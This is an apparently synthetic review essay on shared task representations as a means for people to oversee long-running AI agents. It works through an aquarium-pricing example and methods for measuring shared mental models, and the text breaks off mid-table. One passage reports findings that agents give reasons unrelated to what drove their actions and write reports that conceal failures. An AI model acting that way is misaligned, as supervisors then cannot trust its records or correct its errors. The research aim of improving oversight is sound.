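# Shared task representations as a tool for human oversight of AI agents

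## What a shared task representation is

A shared task representation is a record of a job in progress that both a person and an AI system can read. It includes the goal, the conditions the result must meet, the progress so far, the next steps, and the choices the system made that its instructions left open. The idea draws on research on human teams, in which psychologists have argued since about 1990 that people work better together when they understand the task in similar ways. Its use with AI is newer and has the narrower purpose of helping a person catch the system's mistakes.

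An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The supervisor is the person who must judge the agent's work and step in when it is wrong. This is often the user who typed the request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such a user has to pursue their own goal and oversee the system at the same time.

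### Why the full log is not enough

Most agents give their supervisors a trace, a step-by-step log of what the agent did and the reasons it gave. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical trace as containing the planned steps, a description of each action and its motive, summaries of groups of actions, citations and screenshots. Reading the whole trace is a sensible way to supervise a short job, and many jobs are short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

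Coding agents are already well past that. In the sessions analysed in *TraceLab* (2026), users made more than nine requests on average, and each request took the agent around eight steps and eleven tool calls, so an ordinary session involves roughly a hundred tool calls. In *Building to the Test* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude took 92 to 177 turns on a programming job without an automatic checker. With one, it took 212 to 968 turns, over as much as three hours and forty minutes. Tasks are also getting longer, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that models have nearly saturated the group's newly expanded suite of long tasks.

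*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve researchers and research engineers who hand work to agents almost daily. The agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and nine of the twelve participants estimated that they needed an hour or more to make sense of the results. All twelve had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why.

Length is only part of the problem, because the line that matters often looks like every other line. One of the twelve found by accident that the agent had capped a sample at 20 when the design called for 2,000. Another lost an experiment to one wrong if-statement, and caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, add that the evidence for such a choice is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.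 For instance, an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset changes which population the analysis describes, and the final report may not show it.

A supervisor can't approve every action in advance during a long unattended run, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes. Asking the agent questions afterwards works for a supervisor who knows what to ask, but Suh and colleagues found that the harder part is discovering which decisions to ask about.

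### A family at the aquarium

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. They asked it how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits in a year. This request will serve as an example throughout.

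To find the saving, the agent has to add up the day tickets for four visits and subtract the price of the passes, but ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The request lacks details that affect the price, including whether the family lives in Washington State, whose residents have their own prices, and the days of the visits, since the aquarium's prices change from day to day. In half of the attempts, the agent also could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one.

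Suppose the family's passes cost $300 in total, an adult day ticket costs $35, the five-year-old's costs $25, and the two-year-old gets in free.

| What the agent works from | Day tickets, four visits | Saving from the passes |
|---|---|---|
| The prices above | $380 | $80 |
| A guess of $20 for the child's ticket | $360 | $60 |
| A resident discount of $5 on each adult ticket | $340 | $40 |
| Cheaper days, with adult tickets at $25 | $300 | nothing |
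| Cheaper days and the resident discount | $260 | a loss of $40 |

The arithmetic is right in every row. Only the inputs differ, and they are enough to turn good advice into bad.

These gaps also need to be filled in different ways. The family knows where it lives, so the agent could ask. The child's price is a fact about the aquarium that someone has to look up. The choice of day is harder because it depends on what the question means, which can't be looked up. Three participants noticed that prices varied, and between them they wanted the average, the highest and the weekend price.

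### What goes into the record

For the aquarium request, a shared task representation might read as follows.

| Part | What it holds | Aquarium example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the work is for | Find what the family saves with annual passes |
| Requirements | Conditions that must hold for the result to be correct | All four people counted; four visits; the aquarium's current prices |
| State | What is done, and what is missing | Adult price found; child's price not found |
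| Plan | The steps still to come | Total the tickets, subtract the passes |
| Assumptions | Choices the agent made where the instructions were silent | Not Washington residents; one day's price for every visit; child's ticket estimated |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues drew the distinction between requirements and assumptions and built a display around it. A requirement is something one can put on a checklist before the work starts. An assumption is a decision that affects the result but is hard to foresee, so it tends to come up only after the agent has started. The same matter can move from one category to the other. If the family had written that it lived in Seattle, for example, residency would have been a requirement.

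*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list for longer collaborations that overlaps with this one. It includes goals, and plans with their commitments and dependencies. It also includes roles, capabilities and authority, meaning who can do what and who may decide. This last entry describes the team more than the task, a distinction that goes back to research on human crews.

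### Where the idea comes from

A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, used to explain it and predict what it will do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a 2022 theoretical review, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and Philip Johnson-Laird, who developed it into a theory in the early 1980s. Mental models are simplifications, and can be useful even when they are quite wrong. The review cites Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's clear key many more times than they need to, which works even though they misunderstand the machine.

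Around 1990, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas (and, according to Lim and Klein (2006), Sharolyn Converse) extended the idea of a mental model from individuals to teams. They wanted to explain how expert teams could coordinate smoothly without needing to discuss it, as DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) recount in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, developed the explanation that if team members have similar knowledge of the job and of one another, each can predict what the others will soon need and provide it without being asked. Bisbey et al. give the example of a surgical team, whose nurses and physicians have separate expertise but anticipate each other's needs and know whom to look to when something goes wrong. A shared mental model is therefore a set of mental models, one per member,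 that match closely enough for the members to predict one another.

Researchers saw teams coordinate silently and inferred that shared knowledge made this possible. Sixteen years after the idea was first proposed, Hoeft (2006) still called the link an "oft-noted hypothesis" in a dissertation that set out to test it on sixty two-person teams. Cannon-Bowers and Salas (2001), who originated the idea, wrote in *Reflections on shared cognition* that it was still unsettled what a team must share, what "shared" means, how to measure it and which outcomes to expect from it. Later studies have linked matching mental models with better team performance.

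The 1993 chapter proposed that each team member holds up to four mental models. One covers the task and its procedures, another the equipment, another the teammates, and the last the team's roles and habits of communication. Later writers mostly combine these into two, a model of the task and a model of the team. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) reports an experiment with 56 pairs of students on a flight-combat simulator, in which the two models could be distinguished in the data.

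The aquarium family benefits from knowing both that the aquarium has separate prices for residents, which is knowledge of the task, and that this agent tends to estimate a price when it cannot find one, which is knowledge of the teammate. Knowledge of the teammate is arguably more useful, since it helps the supervisor know where to look, but a shared task representation contains mainly knowledge of the task.

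The analogy with expert crews has limits. A crew builds its common understanding through training and long practice. A supervisor who comes back to an overnight run has had neither, so the record has to supply that understanding. The theory was also developed to explain how people act together without friction, but a supervisor needs some friction where the agent's version of the job differs from the right one.

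### Record, supervisor and agent

The phrase "shared understanding" can refer to at least three different things: the record on the screen, the supervisor's knowledge, and whatever inside the agent drives its actions. Norman made a similar distinction for machines in general, between the system, its designer's model of it, and the user's mental model of it. Lindley and colleagues also distinguish human mental models from machine representations, and they use "understands" for an agent only as shorthand for the representations it maintains and the actions it produces.

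Giving people a shared record does not ensure that they have the same understanding. In one scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed, members and agents shared a repository. When an agent asked the group one question, three members gave three different answers. Nobody had noticed the disagreement until then, although everyone had access to the same files.

In the 2022 review's terms, a supervisor who reads the record in the middle of a run gains "situation awareness", a grasp of present circumstances. The review reserves "mental model" for long-term knowledge. For example, knowing that this run used non-resident prices is situation awareness, while knowing that residents have their own prices is part of a mental model. A supervisor who doesn't know about resident prices can read the line about residency and see nothing wrong.

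The gap on the agent's side is harder to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. They also cite findings that agents give reasons that do not reflect what drove their actions, and write reports that conceal failures. Faithfulness is the degree to which the record matches what the agent actually did and relied on, and it may be very low even when the record is fluent.

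### Three ways to be out of step

With three objects and the outside world in play, things can come apart in several places, and three of them matter most for oversight.

The agent may understand the task differently from the supervisor, as when it prices tickets for out-of-state visitors but the family lives in Tacoma. It may have a fact wrong, such as using $20 for a child's ticket that costs $25. The record may also misstate what the agent did, as when it lists the aquarium's own prices but the agent took its figure from a reseller's page.

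Someone who reads only the log cannot always tell whether it is unfaithful or a faithful account of a false state. In another task from the same study, the log listed three items as added to a restaurant cart. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The log was faithful to a false state if the agent carried on as though there were three items, but unfaithful if the agent's later steps relied on there being two.

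Agreement between supervisor and agent removes the mismatch between them, but not any error they share. Suppose the supervisor sees "child's ticket: $20", finds it plausible and accepts it. The two now agree on that point, but the answer is still $20 too low. Nancy Cooke, whose work on measuring team knowledge the 2022 review draws on, said that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". The literature therefore distinguishes the convergence of two mental models, or how closely they match each other, from the accuracy of either, or how closely it matches the facts or an expert's model.

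The supervisor and agent can also converge on a wrong answer, as when the supervisor persuades the agent to abandon a correct figure. And if the record is unfaithful, the supervisor has agreed only with its text, and the agent may be doing something else.

### From display to correction

A record improves oversight only if the interface shows it and the supervisor reads the part that matters, notices that something there does not fit, judges the result correctly, and then intervenes in a way that corrects it.

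Each link can fail separately. The aquarium supervisor may skim past the list of assumptions, or read "child's ticket estimated" and not realize that four visits multiply the error. A supervisor who notices this may decide the estimate is close enough. One who rejects the answer may still not get a better one. Two participants in the study asked for resident prices, and the system failed to provide them in either case.

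Each step depends on the one before it, so their success rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that supervisors read the crucial entry in 90% of the runs that contain an error, notice the problem in 70% of those, judge the result correctly in 80% of those, and intervene well in 90% of those. Fewer than half of the errors would then get fixed (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45). A display that got every supervisor to read the entry would raise that only to about 50%.

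It therefore matters which link an experiment measures. Suh and colleagues had fourteen researchers review long agent runs, once with Atlas, which draws the agent's decisions as a branching tree, and once with an ordinary chat workspace. Participants reported that Atlas made the decisions more transparent and the workload lighter. This is encouraging evidence that Atlas helps people read a run, and perhaps notice problems in it, but a supervisor can find a display clear and still approve a wrong answer.

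## How to measure whether two mental models match

A supervisor who finds a display clear may still understand the task differently from the agent. Checking this requires comparing two bodies of knowledge that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists who study human teams have the same problem, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe their methods by how they elicit what each person knows, represent the structure of that knowledge, and score the match. About half of the 23 studies DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus reviewed did not try to represent the structure.

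Different measures can give different results for the same people. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010) had 56 four-person teams of students govern a simulated city. The students then rated how closely each pair of key decisions was related, ranked the decisions by priority, and rated the importance of each one. The three measures agreed little, although they covered the same decisions. The choice of measure also changes how strongly a match correlates with team performance.

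### Eliciting what people know

Relatedness ratings are among the most common methods. The researcher analyses the task, lists concepts involved in it, and asks each person to rate how related every pair of concepts is, for instance from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes a study that did this with 96 pairs of students playing a flight simulator, using eight concepts such as "find the enemy" and "protect your teammate". The ratings show which ideas a person connects without requiring them to describe their own thinking.

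The number of ratings grows quickly, because n concepts make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Eight concepts need 28 ratings and twenty need 190. A high rating also doesn't show how two concepts are related. Someone could rate residency and ticket price as closely related whether they believe residents pay more or less. Causal mapping addresses this by having people state whether one concept influences the other, whether the influence is positive or negative, and how strong it is. The researchers in the flight study considered causal mapping more tedious and left it until last, hoping that people who had finished the easier measures would persevere.

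In concept mapping, people put the concepts in order. The students in the flight study arranged theirs in the sequence a mission requires. This works well for comparing procedures, for example to check whether the supervisor and the agent would both look up the child's price before adding up the tickets. But a sequence captures less structure than a network of relations.

In card sorting, people sort cards describing critical incidents into whatever piles make sense to them. For the aquarium request, the cards might read "the site gives no child's price" and "the family hasn't said where it lives", and one person might sort them into things to look up and things to ask about. The piles show the categories a person thinks in, but not how those categories relate to each other. Whoever wrote the cards has also already decided which incidents matter.

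Free descriptions can turn up concepts that nobody thought to put on a list. People explain the task in their own words, or the researcher records what they say to each other, and a coder then picks out the concepts and the links between them. The coding takes many hours and a good deal of judgement, and it is hard to compare two people who mentioned different things.

### Feeling aligned and being aligned

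A questionnaire takes far less work. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) reduces more than 300 items from earlier research to twenty. Each item completes the sentence "Team members have a similar understanding about…", and people respond on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). There are four items each on equipment, execution, interaction, team composition and timing, including "how best to perform our tasks", "each other's abilities" and "our deadlines". The questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no analysis of the task, so a surgical team and a software team can use the same one.

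In a sample of 288 people who work in teams, answers to the questionnaire were highly consistent with one another, with an internal reliability of 0.94 out of a possible 1. Scores also correlated at 0.66 with an earlier four-item scale, but that scale measures perceptions too. The correlation therefore suggests that the questionnaire measures a stable impression, which may still be mistaken.

The weakness of these items is that respondents have to compare their own understanding with other people's, which they can't see. A disagreement that nobody has noticed therefore doesn't affect the answers. Members of the scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed gave three different answers to one question from an agent, yet the team would probably have scored well the day before. Van Rensburg and colleagues warn of such false indications, and cite an earlier finding that perceived similarity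 is associated with a team's viability, while actual similarity is associated with its performance.

Research on people and machines has the same weakness. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, point to a study that linked shared mental models with trust in virtual agents but relied on participants' own assessments of how good the shared model was. People who trust an agent may assume that it sees the task as they do, which would produce the correlation even if the models didn't match. A supervisor who assumes that the agent used resident prices will report excellent alignment and have no reason to check.

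### From ratings to a network

A full set of relatedness ratings is hard to compare by eye, so many researchers first reduce it to a network. They usually use Pathfinder, an algorithm that, at its standard settings, removes the direct link between two concepts whenever an indirect route between them consists entirely of stronger links. Suppose the supervisor rates day price and visits at 7, day price and child's age at 6, and visits and child's age at 3. Pathfinder removes the link between visits and child's age because both links in the route through day price are stronger.

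The software's manual, *Pathfinder 9.0*, describes two parameters that control this pruning. The parameter q limits how many links an indirect route may have, and r sets how the steps of a route combine into one distance. Setting q to one less than the number of concepts and r to infinity gives the sparsest network. A missing link in such a network means that the person's ratings made an indirect route between the two concepts stronger than the direct one, though the person may still have rated the direct connection quite highly.

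The software also computes a coherence score, which can help identify careless raters. Two concepts that relate to all the others in similar ways should usually be related to each other, and coherence measures how closely a person's ratings follow this pattern. According to the developers' website, *Pathfinder Networks*, a coherence below 0.15 may mean that the rater did not take the task seriously or did not understand the concepts. In one study of physics knowledge, coherence rose steadily with expertise.

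### Scoring the match

The most widely used score for comparing two Pathfinder networks is C, for "closeness". Each concept's fraction is the number of neighbours it has in both networks divided by the number it has in at least one. C is the average of these fractions over all concepts.

This example uses five concepts from the aquarium request: pass price (A), day price (D), visits (V), residency (R) and child's age (K). The supervisor links D–V, D–R, D–K and A–K. The agent links D–V, D–K, A–K and A–R. They disagree about residency, which the supervisor links to the day price and the agent links to the pass price.

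| Concept | Supervisor's neighbours | Agent's neighbours | Shared ÷ all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass price (A) | K | K, R | 1/2 |
| Day price (D) | V, R, K | V, K | 2/3 |
| Visits (V) | D | D | 1 |
| Residency (R) | D | A | 0 |
| Child's age (K) | D, A | D, A | 1 |

So C = (1/2 + 2/3 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 ≈ 0.63.

That match could be partly luck. Nobody has worked out what values of C to expect by chance, so the software uses a simpler score, S. This is the number of links the two networks share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Here S is 3/5, or 0.6. Five concepts allow ten possible links, and two people who each picked four of them at random would share three or more about 12% of the time. With so few concepts, a score of 0.6 is fairly weak evidence that two parties share any understanding.

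Researchers can also skip the network and correlate the raw ratings. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* reports that Lim and Klein tried both approaches and got very similar results.

A bigger problem for oversight is that C gives every link the same weight. A second agent might get residency right but connect the number of visits with the pass price instead of the day price. Its C with the supervisor would again be 0.63. If this agent therefore counts the day tickets only once, it puts their cost at $95 instead of $380 and tells the family that the passes would lose them $205, when they would save $80. The first agent's mistake is much less serious. If it leads that agent to leave the resident discount off the day tickets, the agent overstates the saving by $40 for a family from Washington State, and a family from Oregon is unaffected.

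The links also don't include values. Both parties link the child's age to the day price, so that concept gets a full score even if the agent uses $20 for a ticket that costs $25.

Shared mistakes also raise C. If the supervisor also believes that residency affects only the price of a pass, the two networks are identical and C is 1.

### Scoring accuracy against an expert

The usual remedy is to score each party's accuracy in the same way against a third network, drawn by an expert. Suppose the expert connects residency with the day price. If the supervisor and agent share the mistake, their convergence is 1 but their accuracy is only 0.63 each. If only the agent makes the mistake, the supervisor's accuracy is 1 and the convergence is 0.63. The second pair has lower convergence, but only its supervisor can catch the error. Anyone testing whether a record helps oversight should therefore measure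 the supervisor's accuracy and be wary of treating a rise in convergence as a success.

Accuracy scores need an expert, though, and for a new kind of job there may not be one. They also cover only the concepts on the list. *Estimating the Accuracy of Team Mental Models Through Transition-Phase Information-Sharing*, a dissertation, argues that the standard method misses whether a team's information is right, because teams discuss matters that the expert's model leaves out. The five aquarium concepts, for example, leave out the day of the visit, although cheaper days could wipe out the whole saving. The supervisor, the agent and the expert could therefore agree on every link and still give the family bad advice.

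### Inferring a mismatch from what people say

The dissertation's alternative is to extract the team's model from what its members tell each other while planning. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, also work from conversation, and look for specific discrepancies instead of a single score. They sort these into four types:

- a contradiction, where one person believes something and the other believes the opposite;
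- an omission, where one person's model lacks something that the other knows;
- a false belief, which the established facts contradict;
- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or contradicts.

If an agent guessed that the child's ticket cost $20, the guess would be an unsupported belief until someone found that the real price was different, and a false belief after that.

Twenty pairs of people played a video game that required finding and photographing targets. One partner had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other had powerful binoculars and depended on the first for directions. Each pair played four eight-minute levels and talked over an audio channel. A language model then processed the transcripts, updating its estimate of each partner's beliefs after every remark and flagging discrepancies. It found 1,447, between 44 and 176 per pair. Most were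 omissions, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

The average number of discrepancies in a pair's first three levels correlated at 0.56 with the number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz acknowledge that this may only show that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. Their evidence that the count reflects real problems is also weak, because it compares only two pairs. The pair with more discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 points on the targets, and the other scored 8.

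The method also can't distinguish a person who doesn't know something from one who knows it but sees no need to mention it, because it infers an omission when someone has not expressed what their role implies they should know. Expert teams often coordinate without talking, so counting silence as a gap could give them the lowest scores.

An agent writes thousands of words during a long run, while its supervisor may type one request and then nothing for hours. Anyone using the conversation to compare their mental models would learn a lot about what the agent has said it believes, but very little about what the supervisor believes.

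### Inferring a mismatch from what people do

People who say little still act, and their actions depend on what they believe. Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions to the belief. For each team member and each possible belief x, they calculate

p(x | actions) ∝ p(x) × the product of p(action | situation, x) over all the actions so far.

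The program picks the most probable belief for each member, and reports a mismatch if these differ.

Suppose an agent that knows residency matters opens the page of resident prices in 60% of runs, and an agent that doesn't know opens it in 10%. Before the run, the supervisor thinks the agent is equally likely to know or not know. If the agent finishes without opening the page, the probability that it doesn't know is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 69%.

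Seo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated heart surgery tasks. In the first, a trainee anaesthetist has to give a drug called protamine in small doses, because a single large dose can be dangerous, but half of the simulated trainees believe they should give it all at once. Of 300 simulated operations, 155 had this mismatch. The program identified 119 of them (77%) when the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm was done. In the second task, a nurse may fetch the wrong instrument. The program caught 76% of the mismatches a few steps after the request, and 98.5% when given the whole episode, by which time the mistake has usually happened.

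The program also raised many false alarms. Its overall accuracy in the protamine task was 66.3%, or about 199 correct answers out of 300. If 119 of those were mismatches that it caught, it judged only about 80 of the 145 sound teams correctly and raised false alarms for the other 65 or so. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. They would matter more if a supervisor got several a day and learned to ignore them.

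The conditions were also favourable because the simulated staff followed the same rules that the program used to interpret them, including a rule that trainees who understand the procedure communicate more. In a real operating theatre, someone would have to find out which rules staff follow.

A follow-up, *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), learned the rules from real people. Forty participants worked with a simulated robot on two computer tasks, moving boxes and rescuing flood victims, and clicked on where they were heading, which gave the program examples of intentions to learn from. In a second experiment, sixty new participants did the same tasks, half of them with an AI coach. When the coach inferred that the human's and robot's plans fitted together badly, and predicted that a correction would be worth the interruption, it paused the game and recommended a better plan. The coached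 group scored 90.8 on the box task, against 78.6 for the uncoached group, and rescued an average of 6.1 victims, against 5.3.

This is good evidence that the coaching as a whole helps, but it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from detecting the mismatch. The coach could see the entire map, which the participants could not, and it told them what to do. The same advice given at random moments might also have helped, but the experiment had no group that received it that way.

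Researchers can also make inferences from the supervisor's behaviour. Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, classified people's decision strategies as analytic or heuristic from their recorded behaviour in a map-based task. The error rate was about 8% on a map of Chicago and 19% on one of Houston, so even a two-way classification that works well in one setting may be less accurate in another.

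### What counts as the agent's mental model

The worked example took the agent's four links as given. With a language-model agent, it is far from obvious how to obtain them. Srivastava and colleagues say that few studies have measured the match between people and machines partly because an AI's mental model is hard to define and elicit.

One experiment measured how often a participant and an automated adviser agreed on whether conditions were safe for a spacecraft to land. The adviser's answers were fixed in advance. Walsh and Feigh specified their AI's model themselves, programming one version to maximise the team's score and another to maximise its own. Neither method helps much with an agent that nobody programmed line by line. Agreement on a verdict is also a crude measure, since two parties guessing at random between "safe" and "unsafe" will agree about half the time.

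One way to measure the agent's model is to give the agent the rating task and treat its answers as the model. This is easy, and the agent won't tire after 190 pairs. But its answers may come from general knowledge rather than from the run. A language model's training data probably mentions that many attractions charge residents less, so the agent may well rate residency and day price as closely related even if it never considered residency while pricing this family's tickets. The coherence check would not expose this, because ratings based on sound general knowledge would be coherent too. People also give poor accounts of their own thinking, but researchers who use people's ratings can at least draw on decades of studies that relate those ratings to team performance.

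Another candidate is the text the agent works from, such as its plan and its list of assumptions. This text is closer to what drives the agent's behaviour, although an agent can write down an assumption and then not act on it. The model's internal activity is closer still, but few supervisors have the access and expertise to read it.

The last candidate is the pattern in the agent's behavior. An evaluator can rerun the aquarium request with the family living in Seattle and check whether the agent changes the day price, then change the child's age, and then the number of visits. Two things are linked if changing one changes how the agent handles the other.

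These definitions can give different scores for the same agent. Suppose the agent's ratings produce the same network as the supervisor's, so C is 1, but the repeated runs confirm every link except the one between residency and day price, because the agent charges the same whatever the address. The network drawn from its behaviour lacks that link, and C falls to 0.73. The second score is more useful for catching errors, because what the family pays depends on what the agent did, not on how it rated the concepts.

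The rating task may still be worth giving because it takes much less work than repeating the job. It is sensible to give it several times, changing the order of the pairs and the wording of the concepts. Answers that change with the wording are weak evidence of a stable model. Even if the answers stay the same, the agent may not act on the links it reports, so a few repeated runs would be needed to test the links that affect the result most.

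## What matching mental models predict in human teams

A score such as C is useful only if it predicts something. In theory, team members whose mental models match closely will work together better and achieve more. Researchers have tested this for more than twenty years, mostly in laboratory studies of small, short-lived teams, and have found a moderate link. It is less clear that matching models help a supervisor, because these teams had to act together, while a supervisor has to judge someone else's work.

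### Pairs in a flight simulator

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* reports an early test, a flight-combat experiment in which 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related, some about the task and some about the team, and an algorithm compared the partners' networks of ratings. The researchers also measured each pair's performance in the missions and its team process, meaning coordination, cooperation and communication.

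Pairs with more similar models later worked together better, and this accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance (full mediation). Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, add that the direct relationship between similarity and performance was not statistically significant. They also describe a similar experiment from 2005, in which matching models of the task predicted how well people worked together and performed, but matching models of the team did not.

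The effects in the first experiment may have been small. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list one study of 56 teams, probably this one, in which matching models correlated 0.17 with process and 0.14 with performance. With 56 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so experiments of this size can easily miss a real effect or disagree with one another.

### The pooled results

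A meta-analysis gets around this by combining many studies and giving the larger ones more weight. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies of about 1,500 teams and found that matching models correlated 0.33 with performance and 0.22 with process. Both figures are corrected for imprecise measurement, which tends to lower the observed correlation. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The uncorrected figures are 0.29 and 0.20.

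The correlation between matching mental models and team performance was fairly consistent across settings. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that its true value lies between 0.22 and 0.44 in 80% of settings. For team process the range is wider, from −0.06 to 0.50, so in some settings teams with matching models may work together no better than other teams.

Some of this variation depends on how the researchers captured the models.

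| Method | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder networks | 0.31 (3 studies) | 0.31 (5 studies) |
| Concept maps and card sorting | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires and rating scales | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |
| All methods | 0.22 (17 studies) | 0.33 (19 studies) |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that a measure predicts process only if it captures how knowledge is organised, while almost any measure predicts performance. But they warn against fine comparisons between methods, and the Pathfinder figure for process comes from only 116 teams. The questionnaire figure is an average of conflicting results, with an estimated range from −0.52 to 0.43.

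*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, a larger review by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus from the same year, covers 65 studies of team cognition as a whole, including transactive memory, in which members know different things and each knows whom to ask. Team cognition correlated with performance at 0.38. The correlation was 0.44 when someone rated the performance and 0.31 when the researchers used an objective measure such as a simulation score. For agreement between mental models alone, the figures were 0.37 and 0.25. Part of the difference may arise because raters notice how well a team's members understand one another and give the team credit for that.

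Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues updated this review in 2017 in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*. The overall correlation with performance was 0.35 across 107 studies, close to the earlier figure. In 2010, transactive memory had predicted performance better than shared mental models did (0.44 against 0.32), but in the update shared mental models were the better predictor (0.39 against 0.29). Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that modern teams depend more on a common understanding because they are more specialised and spread out. The differences between subgroups in this literature may also simply be unstable.

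### How large is a correlation of 0.33?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Here, 0.33² ≈ 0.11, so differences in how well members' models match account for about 11% of the variation in team performance. The rest is associated with other factors, such as skill, motivation, equipment, luck and measurement error.

Suppose we split 200 teams at the median, once by how well their members' mental models match and once by performance. If both measures follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, the share of closely matched teams that perform above the median is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. When r is 0.33, that is about 61 of the 100 closely matched teams.

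| | Above-median performance | Below-median performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 teams with closer matches | 61 | 39 |
| 100 teams with looser matches | 39 | 61 |

If there were no relationship, every cell would be 50. With the correlation of 0.25 for objective measures, the 61 would be 58. An army that trains hundreds of crews might find such a difference worthwhile, but it is little help in predicting whether any one crew will do well.

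### When the link is stronger or weaker

In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) asked which kinds of team show the strongest link between team cognition and performance. They expected shared understanding to matter most in teams that have little else to rely on. For example, a team without a clear leader needs common ground to avoid disagreements that a leader could otherwise settle.

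| Comparison | Correlations with performance |
|---|---|
| Members socially alike / socially mixed | 0.32 / 0.42 |
| One clear leader / shared authority | 0.28 / 0.35 |
| Little / heavy reliance on people outside the team | 0.32 / 0.41 |
| Working at the same time / at different times | 0.36 / 0.22 |
| Same place / same place but communicating online / different places | 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.27 |

The first three rows fit the expectation, but the last two contradict it. Niler and colleagues had predicted that dispersed teams would depend more on shared understanding. However, only six results came from teams working at different times and only three from teams in different places. The two conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters.

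Niler and colleagues then tested whether each condition still made a difference after they controlled for the kind of cognition the studies had measured and how they had measured it. Dispersion in time and place still made a difference, but leadership and social mix did not, although the data on social mix were too sparse for a firm conclusion.

### Does matching cause better performance?

A correlation between matching mental models and team performance could also arise because success makes team members' models more similar. The flight-simulator experiment and Lim and Klein's study of soldiers both measured the models before the performance, which avoids the simplest version of this problem.

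Ability is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two capable people who each learn how a task works will end up with similar models because both models are accurate. They will also perform well, and might do so even if matching itself made no difference.

The published correlations suggest that something of this kind contributes. If matching helped only by improving teamwork, as full mediation implies, its correlation with performance should equal its correlation with process multiplied by the correlation between process and performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus put the correlation between matching and process at 0.22, and cite another meta-analysis that puts the correlation between process and performance at 0.31. Their product is 0.07, far below the observed 0.33. Using the Pathfinder figure for process raises it only to about 0.10. Perhaps measures of process miss the silent coordination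 that the theory is about, since it leaves little for an observer to record. Otherwise, much of the link must come from something else, plausibly ability.

Training experiments offer a stronger test, because researchers can change how well the models match. A common method is cross-training, which teaches each member about the others' jobs. Marks and colleagues (2002) studied it with students in a tank simulation. Lim and Klein include that work among the studies in which shared models benefited teams.

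If teams are randomly assigned to cross-training, prior ability can't explain a difference between them. But cross-training changes more than how well members' mental models match. A tank driver who has learned the gunner's job can also take it over, or notice when the gunner makes a mistake. To isolate the effect of matching, a study would need comparison teams whose members learned just as much in the same time, but each learned something different.

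### When the team agrees on something false

Lim and Klein point out that a team with a shared but mistaken idea of its priorities may have little internal conflict and coordinate smoothly in pursuit of the wrong goal. They therefore expected agreement to help more when the team's mental models were accurate.

They tested this on 71 combat teams in the Singapore army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a sergeant. Ten weeks after the teams formed, 91% of the members rated how closely 14 statements about the task, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks", were related to one another. They did the same for 14 statements about teamwork. Three experienced captains made the same ratings, and the average of their ratings served as the accurate model. Three weeks later, the teams did six exercises in the jungle, including laying an ambush and evacuating casualties,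 while assessors rated their efficiency and the quality of their work.

| Members' models | Agreement and performance | Accuracy and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Of the task | 0.29 | 0.42 |
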